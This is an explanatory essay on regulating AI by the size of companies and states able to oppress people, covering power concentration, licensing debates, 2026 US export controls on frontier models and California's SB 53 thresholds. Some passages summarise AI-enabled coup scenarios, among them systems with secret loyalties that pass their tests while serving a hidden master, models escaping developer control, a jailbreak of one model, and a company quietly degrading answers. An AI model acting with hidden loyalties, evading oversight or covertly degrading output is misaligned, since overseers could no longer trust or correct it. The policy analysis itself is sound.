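# Regulating AI by the Size of the Actor: Thresholds for Companies and States Able to Oppress People

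## Why the size of an actor might matter for oppression

Scale-based regulation of artificial intelligence is the idea that rules on AI should apply to companies and states large enough to oppress people, but not to individuals, researchers or small firms. Supporters consider who holds an AI system and how many people that holder can affect before they consider what the system can do.

AI law already includes tests of size. The European Union and several US states impose duties on developers whose models, revenues or user numbers exceed a set threshold, and the United States restricts sales of advanced chips to whole countries. But the drafters were mostly concerned with accidents or attacks that could kill many people, unfair competition, or a rival's military strength. A threshold that suits one of those dangers may be poorly suited to preventing oppression.

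The idea that domination comes with size is much older than AI. Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* traces it from the early anarchists to the American sociologist Lewis Mumford, who contrasted "democratic technics", which individuals can understand, maintain and operate, with "authoritarian technics", large systems that subordinate individuals to the system's logic. Mumford's way of classifying technologies quickly breaks down for AI because the same program can fit either category, so the proposal classifies the actors that hold the AI instead.

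A hobbyist might use a face-recognition program that anyone can download to sort family photographs on a home computer. An interior ministry can run the same program on the feeds from every street camera in the capital, compare each face with the national register of identity-card photographs, and send police to the address listed for the match. The software is identical, but the ministry also has the cameras, the register and the power of arrest.

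*Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law* (McKenna and Hartzog, 2026) has two terms for this gap. "Scale is more" when the same kind of harm grows with the activity, and "scale is different" when a new kind of harm appears at a certain volume. The paper's example is close to the ministry's cameras. One doorbell that recognises faces identifies whoever walks up to one door, but if enough houses have one, anonymity nearly disappears from every place the public can see. This example also raises a difficulty for the proposal, because the activity is large but each doorbell has a different, small owner, even if one manufacturer supplies them all. A rule based only on the size of the owner would not cover this harm.

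### Power and oppression

Stead and Hobbs define power in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. They draw on the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can carry out its will despite resistance. Power in this sense is everywhere and comes in degrees. A landlord has some power over a tenant, for example, and this is not necessarily wrong.

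Oppression is the sustained use of power by a state, a company or both together to deprive people of rights or choices they cannot effectively defend. This excludes a single wrongful arrest that a court corrects the next morning, and a price rise by a huge retailer whose customers can shop next door. Whether an actor can oppress people therefore depends partly on how well they can defend themselves through courts, elections, a free press or rival suppliers. Measurements of the actor alone cannot establish this, which is a weakness in any purely size-based rule.

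States and companies also differ in the kind of power they hold. A state can coerce people by fining, imprisoning, conscripting or deporting them, and they cannot easily switch to another state. A company can seldom do any of that lawfully, but it can exclude people from a service they need, watch what they do and influence what they believe. Exclusion does more harm when the service is harder to do without. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) raises the possibility that people will come to need AI systems controlled by a handful of corporations to take part in society. Losing an account would then be a serious penalty. States and companies can also combine their power, as when a company sells surveillance tools to a police force.

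### How AI could add to the power of large actors

Surveillance is the clearest example. A police force needs several officers working shifts to follow one suspect day and night, and someone to read their reports. Paying them has always limited how many people a state could watch. Software that recognises faces, transcribes calls and flags the suspicious ones costs money to set up, but adding another thousand people costs little, so the saving is greatest for whoever has the most people to watch. Enforcement can also be automated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes governments in which algorithms process vast numbers of regulatory decisions and penalties without meaningful oversight, so no official has the discretion to drop a case.

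Controlling information is a less direct means of oppression. Most people lose when a few gain too much power, so they have good reason to band together against it, and anyone seeking that power has reason to keep them from seeing what is happening. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the problem by a careers-advice charity, lists several ways AI could help: secret AI development, AI advisers that subtly favour the companies that built them, and lobbying tailored to each legislator. It also says that this is the least studied part of the subject, that nobody yet knows how persuasive AI will be, and that such interference probably would not concentrate power to an extreme degree by itself.

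The most serious change may be the loss of people who can refuse. Every large undertaking has needed many people who found the work at least acceptable. 80,000 Hours gives the examples of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million to run. Soldiers can decline to fire on a crowd, clerks can lose files, and workers can strike. Stead and Hobbs use the term "human redundancy" for the loss of bargaining power people would face if AI took over labour, soldiering and law enforcement and they were no longer needed. They add that heads of state have always depended on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them, and company heads have depended on boards and executives. A leader with AI systems that carry out orders directly needs these people much less. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military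 AI Risks* (2026) argues that human control was necessary to avoid nuclear war in the past, and asks whether AI systems in charge of weapons would leave any room for disobedience.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is the best-known account of this danger. It was written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. A coup has always needed some soldiers and officials to support it and many more to go along with it. If AI systems can do those people's work, a very small group, perhaps one person, could seize a state without persuading anyone else, and established democracies would lose one of their main protections.

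The paper describes three ways this could happen. Developers might build military or government systems that openly obey one leader instead of the law. Someone might give a system a secret loyalty, so that it passes its tests and behaves normally while serving a hidden master, and perhaps builds the same loyalty into the systems it helps create. Or a few people might keep exclusive use of AI that is far better than everyone else's at strategy, weapons design or hacking. To counter these risks, the paper proposes rules forbidding AI systems from assisting in a coup, audits for hidden loyalties, and access to the strongest systems for more than one group.

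There are good reasons to doubt that seizing power with AI would be so easy. 80,000 Hours, which takes the threat seriously, notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies, that armed forces will hopefully demand safeguards before they hand weapons to software, and that capturing one institution is far from controlling everything. Several companies might also keep pace with one another, leaving none with a decisive lead. But the survey also points out that war or rivalry could rush deployment, and that a few battalions have sometimes taken a country because the rest of the army stood aside.

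The coup argument complicates scale-based rules because the dangerous actor may be only a dozen people inside a ministry or a laboratory. Such a group is large only if size is measured by the computing power and AI systems it commands rather than by headcount.

Stead and Hobbs put the coup into a wider scheme. In their account, extreme power concentration needs three conditions together:

- AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power. They may have better models, more hardware, or some existing asset, such as a security service, that AI makes more useful.
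- The actor uses that power to disempower a majority of people, whether politically, economically, by force, or through control of what they know.
- The result becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Control of AI hardware is already concentrated. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly argues that concentration alone does not prove that permanent disempowerment will follow. Anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain how the influence would become harmful and why the usual means of correction would fail. The paper adds that spreading the technology widely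 is not necessarily safe either.

Measures of size such as revenue, computing power and user numbers are relevant at most to the first of Stead and Hobbs's conditions, acquiring power. Their conditions also describe something much more extreme than oppression. A government that uses AI to persecute a minority of 5% and loses office ten years later meets neither the second nor the third condition, but it has still oppressed people. Rules against oppression would therefore have to cover much less extreme cases.

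### Four reasons for rules that depend on size

The reason most relevant to oppression is that larger actors can do more harm. Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, observes that most laws either treat all regulated actors alike or assume that an actor twice as large is twice as harmful (Ohm 2018). For example, a court may set damages at $10,000 for each person wiretapped. Ohm argues that the power and harm of some digital actors grow much faster than their size, and that the law should take this into account. If so, a large actor deserves stricter duties than its market share would suggest.

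How much an actor's size matters depends on the danger. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, separates misuse by small actors, chiefly biological and cyber weapons, from misuse by large ones, which could end in totalitarianism. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* lists the tools that Amodei fears autocracies would turn on their citizens: swarms of autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda personalised over years, and AI strategic advisers. Most of these are of little use without an army, a police force or a mass audience, whereas an engineered virus requires none of them. A rule that exempts small actors is therefore far easier to justify if it aims to prevent oppression than if it aims to prevent mass-casualty attacks, although most thresholds now in law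 address the attacks.

A different sort of reason to regulate by size is that larger firms can more easily afford to comply. Reports, audits and lawyers cost much the same whether a firm has ten staff or ten thousand, and a small firm may not survive the expense. Many American laws exempt small firms for this reason. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) cites a federal labour statute that excuses businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from record-keeping, and a workplace-safety rule that partly exempts those with ten employees or fewer. California's threshold of $500 million in revenue for large AI developers has a similar basis, since the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page describes the developers it targets as "well-resourced". Such thresholds identify firms that can afford to comply, which is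 weak evidence that those firms are dangerous.

Regulators are short of staff and expertise, so they do better to study a few important actors closely than thousands superficially. Under US banking law, for example, the Federal Reserve gives extra scrutiny to banks with at least $250 billion in assets. Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on AI regulation in 2023 with people from academia, civil society and industry, counted agencies' lack of AI expertise among the main obstacles to ambitious rules.

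The last argument concerns the liberty of small actors, which supporters value both for itself and as a safeguard. Students, critics and start-ups who can build and examine AI without permission are a check on those who would monopolise it. Jeremy Howard, in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), feared a society where only groups with massive resources, or a willingness to steal, have the most powerful AI. On that view, heavy regulation of everyone produces the concentration it should prevent.

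The proposal's hardest problem also concerns liberty, because a state usually writes and enforces the rule, and states could themselves be oppressors. 80,000 Hours gives the example of closer government oversight of AI companies, which could make a power grab by a company harder but one by government officials easier. Binding a state requires something its current government cannot easily change, such as a constitution, independent courts or a treaty.

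### Kinds of threshold

Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a set value and applies closer scrutiny to anything above it. The choice of quantity matters more than the value. The face-recognition program is a fair test because a rule against oppression should distinguish the ministry from the hobbyist.

| Kind of rule | What it measures | Example | Does it separate the ministry from the hobbyist? |
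|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | A property of the AI model, such as the computing power that went into training it | The EU's line at 10^25 operations | No. Both run the same model. |
| Entity-based | A property of the organisation, such as revenue, staff or AI spending | The $250 billion line for US banks | Only if the law covers public bodies. A ministry has a budget and no revenue. |
| Use-based | What somebody does with the system | Rules on AI in hiring | Yes, but it also reaches a village police force or a shop. |
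| Number of users | How many people use a service | The EU's line of 45 million monthly users for online platforms | No. The people under the cameras are not users. |
| Country | Where the buyer or developer is | US chip export rules | Not within one country. |

Training compute is the most common measure in AI law so far. It is the total number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers perform to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Hardware makers use a similar abbreviation for operations per second, but the legal thresholds count the total. Engineers often estimate this total for a language model as 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this estimate, training a model with 100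 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The threshold in several US laws, 10^26 FLOP, is about seventeen times higher. One chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to reach that threshold, so developers run many thousands of chips in parallel.

Regulators like training compute as a measure because developers can estimate it before training starts and data centre operators can help to check it. Toner and Fist note that it tracks capability fairly well for a given type of model. They add that it exempts small developers automatically, since the most compute-intensive models of 2023 already cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train. *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues) favours it as a first filter for similar reasons, provided that legislators add tiers, carve-outs and exemptions.

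*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing compute thresholds cover inference, the computing done each time somebody runs a finished model. It also cites four ways for a developer to reach frontier capability while staying under the threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding a model, and using far more computing power at inference. Leaving out inference is a bigger problem for oppression than for most dangers, because watching a city is almost entirely inference, and a ministry that buys its software may never train anything.

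Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive when it covers actors who do not pose the danger, and under-inclusive when it misses actors who do. Bommasani and colleagues advise against generic measures of company size because a headcount test could make both errors. It could miss DeepSeek, a small Chinese company with a hugely influential model, and even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, while covering giant firms from other industries that are only trying AI out. California's legislators acknowledged some under-inclusion in their 2025 statute, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), by stating that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. Toner and Fist make the broader point that discrimination and disinformation do not come mainly from the most advanced systems.

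People also change their behavior to stay under thresholds. US banks must report transactions above $10,000, and Toner and Fist recall that many customers split large payments into smaller ones. A developer close to a compute threshold has the same incentive to count its compute in a way that keeps it under the limit.

Someone also has to measure the actor's size. Bommasani and colleagues, citing an earlier AI rule in New York, warn that letting regulated organisations decide for themselves whether a rule applies to them can lead to widespread "null compliance", in which they conclude that it does not and nothing happens. The solution for a company is an outside inspector, but an interior ministry may well answer to the same government that appoints the inspector.

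## The 2023 proposal to license powerful AI, and the objection that it would concentrate power

A licence is the strictest form of threshold rule. An actor above the threshold needs official approval before it can go ahead, just as a drug company does before it can sell a new medicine. In 2023 several people in and around the AI industry proposed licensing the most capable AI models to protect the public from accidents and misuse. Critics replied that licensing would give a few companies, or the officials who supervise them, power they could use to oppress people.

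### What the proposals asked for

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made the best-known licensing proposal in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023. He asked Congress to create an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could withdraw the licence from a developer that broke its safety standards. Those standards would include tests of whether a model could do dangerous things, such as copy itself and escape its developer's control, and outside experts would audit the results. Altman wanted the threshold to be high enough to exempt small companies, researchers and open-source projects.

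In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues, many of them connected to OpenAI or Google, made a fuller case for regulation in a white paper, *Frontier AI Regulation*. They saw three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly in a new model, a developer cannot reliably prevent misuse once people are using it, and copies spread easily. They wanted government to set safety standards, make developers register and report, and enforce the rules. Enforcement could mean giving a supervisory authority the power to punish, or requiring a licence to release a frontier model and possibly to train one. Altman had put licensing first, but the white paper treated it as one option.

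The white paper's definition of frontier AI covers general-purpose models that could have dangerous abilities. It leaves out narrow models, such as a program built only to predict how toxic a compound is, so it would also leave out the interior ministry's face-recognition program.

### Howard's argument

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, began *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* as a review of the white paper, looking for its weaknesses. He thinks that if AI progress stalls, licensing would do only modest harm, by protecting some established companies from competition. The serious danger, in his view, arises if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, which is the case the white paper was written for.

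Howard begins by noting that these models are general-purpose tools, like a computer or a pen, whose makers cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse them. Anyone with a copy of a model can fine-tune it (train it further on new data for a new task), so a safety test before release cannot establish what the copy will do afterwards. A supporter of licensing can accept this and still want to make misuse less likely, since regulators rarely insist on guarantees. But the point is serious for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because their developers can never offer the assurances that a company can offer about a model on its own servers.

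Preventing misuse therefore means preventing direct access to the model. The public gets a filtered service such as ChatGPT, while the company keeps the model itself. Howard then argues that people with full access have a large advantage over everyone else. They can use the model without filters, study and alter its parameters, and use it to build a better successor, so their lead grows with each generation. If most people got their information through one secret model, its owner could shape what they believe and censor what they see. Even the governments supervising the company would know less about the model than the company did.

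Anyone who wants power would then have good reason to get hold of a full model. In 2023 Howard put the price of training one at about $100 million, which most governments and many corporations could afford. Others could steal a copy, or work their way into senior jobs at the companies or the government departments making the decisions. The licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". So the rule could cause the concentration of power that Howard fears.

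Howard also thinks enforcement would require oppressive surveillance. The graphics chips in gaming computers can train AI models, and volunteers could pool them over the internet, so a government that wanted to enforce its threshold would have to monitor personal computers. The essay quotes the policy researcher Yo Shavit, who proposed monitoring mechanisms for AI chips but considered policing citizens' own machines "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

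These last two arguments are in tension. If people can easily copy models, or train them on pooled home computers, a few licensed companies could not remain the only ones with the most powerful models for long. Howard partly reconciles the arguments by supposing that copies would leak mainly to criminals and the powerful, but the essay's list of people who would have the models includes anyone with a friend willing to share the file. The claim that licensing would concentrate power is more convincing if copying is hard, but then the claim that licensing is unenforceable is much weaker.

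Howard would rather regulate how AI is used. People who do harm with AI would be liable for it, high-risk applications would face special rules, and anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it. This approach could reach the ministry's cameras if the law applied to public bodies. The essay also argued that society had time to wait, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. That argument now looks weak, because by mid-2026 the US government was restricting models that could find unknown software flaws and write working code to exploit them. But faster progress makes Howard's warning about concentrated power more pressing, since it applies only if AI becomes very capable.

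### Monoculture and private gatekeepers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued against licensing at about the same time. According to Howard, they foresaw five risks if only a handful of companies could develop the best models. Two come from monoculture, in which many products rely on the same few models. One security flaw could expose all those products at once, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's software might be rejected by every other employer's. The companies would also set the boundaries of acceptable speech, shape people's attitudes and opinions, and gain undue influence over their regulators (regulatory capture).

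The applicant's case fits the definition of oppression better than it may seem. Rejection by one employer is a nuisance, but a person whom every employer rejects for the same hidden reason has lost a choice and has no obvious way to defend it. All five risks depend on there being few suppliers, though, which can also happen without licensing.

Training costs also restrict who can build frontier models. In the 2026 essay *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, far above Howard's figure for 2023. Konwinski accepts that advanced AI could help people build biological weapons or mount cyberattacks, but objects that a few private companies now decide who may work at the frontier and which lines of research they may follow. Universities that produced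 many of the founding ideas can barely get access to the systems built on them. Konwinski calls this a "permissioned frontier", in which companies control access even without a licensing law.

The essay's main example is a policy that let Anthropic silently worsen some of its product's answers when users seemed to be using it to train competing systems. The company reversed the policy after researchers objected, but Konwinski thinks the real problem was that it assumed the decision was its own to make. He proposes a research commons, in which public, philanthropic and company money would give independent scientists the computing power and models to work at the frontier. He concedes that even a well-funded commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. It would therefore reduce their control over research without removing their lead.

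### How supporters of licensing can reply

Supporters can point first to the exemption for small developers. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, shows how narrow the scope could be. The plan relies on binding safety standards and government inspection, so it is not quite a licensing scheme, but it includes a power to stop development or release. It covers a developer only if it has trained or begun to train a model using at least 10^26 operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A student, a hospital or an ordinary start-up would meet neither condition.

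The exemption is a good answer to the charge that licensing would burden small firms with paperwork, but it does not really answer Howard, who was worried about who can reach the frontier. A firm is exempt only while it stays behind the frontier, and must satisfy the regulator as soon as it is about to catch up. The exemption also does not help a small firm that wants to download and modify a frontier model that its developer is not allowed to publish.

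A better reply is that a government agency can be held publicly accountable. A company can refuse a customer or weaken a product without giving reasons, whereas a legislature can make an agency explain itself to a court. Under ARI's plan, only senior officials in named posts could issue an emergency order to halt a model. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. These limits address Howard's fear of a licensing board, although they work only if the courts are independent and the government obeys them.

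Supporters can also say that Howard compares licensing with the wrong alternative. AI chips and computing capacity are already concentrated in a few hands, and the leading developers kept their best models closed when no law required it. The realistic alternative to a few supervised companies may therefore be a few unsupervised ones, and Konwinski's essay is good evidence for this. A supporter might say that inspecting these companies adds nothing to their lead. Howard would answer that a legal barrier can outlast the economic one. Training costs for a given level of ability may fall, but a licensing law stays in force until somebody repeals it.

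ARI's plan would require developers to address five risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation (particularly by foreign states) and loss of control over AI systems. Oppression is not one of them, so a developer could meet every standard and then sell its model to a domestic police force for mass surveillance.

### How the US government came to control releases in 2026

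Congress never required a licence for AI models, and California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. The federal government gained control by other means. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and offered it to a few partners instead of the public.

On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It directs agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US electronic surveillance abroad, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners,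 and can work with officials to choose those partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the same section rules out interpreting it as authority for mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which imposes an export licence requirement on one company immediately. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before it gave any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to Mythos or its new general-release model, Fable. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

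On 26 June Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The same day, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the administration's request. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) described this as part of an "unprecedented government vetting of AI products". Commerce dropped the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. In July, Commerce cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release after a preview for about 20 vetted partners, as Stan (2026) reported on 8 July in *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*.

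Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by the middle of that month officials were dictating which companies and organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied to CNBC that the government provides approvals for private companies' releases. That denial is hard to reconcile with the clearance of GPT-5.6, unless "approval" means only a formal legal permit.

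### The legal basis

Mayer Brown sets out two legal grounds for the Commerce letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

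Both grounds are open to challenge. Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely, without receiving the technology or source code behind it, is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. A rule about military intelligence in particular countries is also an odd basis for excluding every foreign person. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

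Legal commentators disagreed about how far the government's authority went. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found it at least plausible on its face, most clearly for a model's weights, but doubted that remote use counts as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog noted that the administration had itself rescinded the rule that would have put model weights on the export control list. As Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out, a mandatory licence would have needed a statute, and the June order invoked none.

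The order and the letter do not formally contradict each other, because the clause against mandatory licensing applies only to its own section and another clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law. But a developer that had watched Anthropic lose two products overnight had an obvious reason to agree to the next voluntary request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, makes this inference about OpenAI. The inference is reasonable, though OpenAI's public explanation was that a short delay offered the best path to wider availability.

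### The criteria

Hacking ability was clearly the main concern, but the government had not made public the level at which it would intervene. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed the government had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, meaning a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and found that it exposed a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find.

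The government described the problem as much more serious. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak made a cyberweapon usable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official said the company's handling of the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. If trust was a criterion, the government was partly judging the developer's conduct, and Anthropic could not have used any benchmark to find out in advance whether it would pass. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Some observers suspected retaliation because Anthropic was then in court with the Pentagon over a separate dispute,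 but the jailbreak also gives the government a plausible security motive.

In August the White House completed the framework promised in the June order, but it had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). It was unclear even which models the framework covered. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes similar confusion about the trusted partner programme.

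ARI claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". The part about unspecified criteria is well supported, since the benchmark is classified and the framework is secret. But "regularly preventing" is too strong for the cases described here, in which the government interrupted access to two Anthropic models and delayed the full launch of one OpenAI model, and relented within about three weeks each time.

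### Who gained power

Howard was right that a very small group could gain control over access, and that outsiders would fare worst. Small developers cannot plan for rules they have not seen, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies had read the unpublished framework while open-source developers were largely left out.

But the government gained more power than the companies did, contrary to what Howard's argument had suggested. It made Anthropic withdraw products from its own customers, and officials took over decisions about early access that developers used to make. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that an administration able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions from it, including limits on what its models may output. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one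 political party early access to a new model before an election and denying it to the other. Neither organization describes an actual case. The concern is that secrecy would make such abuses very difficult to discover.

This may not count against licensing in general, because the United States had the effects of a licence without the law that would normally limit it. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) called the system worse than formal licensing because it gives a company so little to dispute. Even while protesting, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent statutory process. The events of 2026 are therefore better evidence against discretionary decisions made in secret than against licensing under published rules and court review.

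A published statute would still leave a gap that matters particularly for oppression, because the threshold does not bind the government. Under the June order, an intelligence agency sets the threshold, which applies to developers' models. The government may receive the most capable models up to a month before other trusted partners do. The order calls for restrictions on how the government uses that access, but leaves the details to a framework that the White House has kept secret.

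## California's compute and revenue thresholds, and the laws that copied them

California's SB 53 of 2025 covers any developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, with stricter duties for those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Because these thresholds are public, a developer can work out in advance whether the rules apply. Anthropic could not do this under the federal government's secret criteria. New York and Illinois now have similar laws, and members of Congress have drafted federal versions. All of these aim to prevent catastrophes such as an AI-assisted biological attack, and none is directed at oppression.

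### SB 1047 and the governor's veto

State Senator Scott Wiener made California's first attempt with SB 1047 in 2024. The bill used the threshold of 10^26 operations, and a later draft added the condition that training the model cost more than $100 million. Chips improve every year, so the same number of operations keeps getting cheaper, and universities and start-ups might one day be able to afford 10^26. The cost condition would have stopped the law from gradually spreading to them.

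Developers above both thresholds would have had heavy duties, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarises in its July analysis of the later bill. Before training a model, they would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut the whole system down. They would have had to hire an outside auditor and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies that rent out computing clusters would have had to find out whether a customer intended to train a covered model. A new state board could have changed the definition of a covered model as the technology developed.

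Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

The objection about use is more relevant to oppression, because a rule about sensitive data or critical decisions could cover the interior ministry's cameras. But California's next bill kept the compute threshold and did not add a test of how the AI is used.

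### How SB 53 acquired its revenue test

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, at first used only a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Because the experts thought a compute threshold worked best as a first filter, the Assembly committee and Wiener agreed in July to add a revenue test of $100 million. The stated reason was to spare smaller start-ups. The committee cited Anthropic, which had proposed a transparency law with the same figure nine days before the hearing.

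By September the figure had risen to $500 million. The committee's analysis that month lists the increase among several changes meant "to address opposition concerns", but does not name anyone who asked for it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, both industry groups, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless the legislature made further changes.

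In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and the two trade associations opposed any size test. They called for rules based on the model's risk rather than the developer's size, and quoted the California Report's warning that size tests could miss companies such as DeepSeek. The associations represent large technology companies, which would benefit if smaller rivals had the same duties. Their argument is still good for biological weapons, but less convincing for oppression, which usually takes the resources of a large actor.

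Anthropic supported the bill and its focus on large companies. It told the committee that smaller firms were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. The company acknowledged that the bill would mostly write into law what it and other leading developers already did. Such a law prevents a company from quietly abandoning its safety practices, but does little to reduce its power.

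The September amendments weakened the bill in other ways too. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped whistleblower protections for contractors. They also removed the attorney general's power to redefine which developers the law covers, and instead required the California Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature. Newsom signed the bill that month, and it took effect in January 2026.

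### Which duties depend on revenue

SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

| Duty or penalty under SB 53 | Who is subject to it |
|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions | Every frontier developer |
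| Report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Every frontier developer |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer |
| Respect legal protections for safety staff who report catastrophic risks | Every frontier developer |
| Write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers |
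| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Large frontier developers |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months | Large frontier developers |
| Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally | Large frontier developers |
| Face a fine of up to $1 million per violation | Large frontier developers |

Under SB 53, even a frontier developer with no revenue must report incidents and publish basic facts about its models, although the law's fines do not apply to it. Some accounts omit these lighter duties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes SB 53 as covering only developers with revenue above $500 million.

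The fine hardly depends on a company's size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold and 0.002% for one with $50 billion in revenue. SB 1047 would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first offence, and 30% for a repeat. If that computing had cost $1 billion, the largest first penalty would have been $100 million. Ohm's argument that harm can grow faster than an actor's size supports tying penalties to training cost over setting a flat maximum.

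### What counts as a catastrophic risk

Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", so the meaning of that term matters as much as the thresholds. SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

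- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

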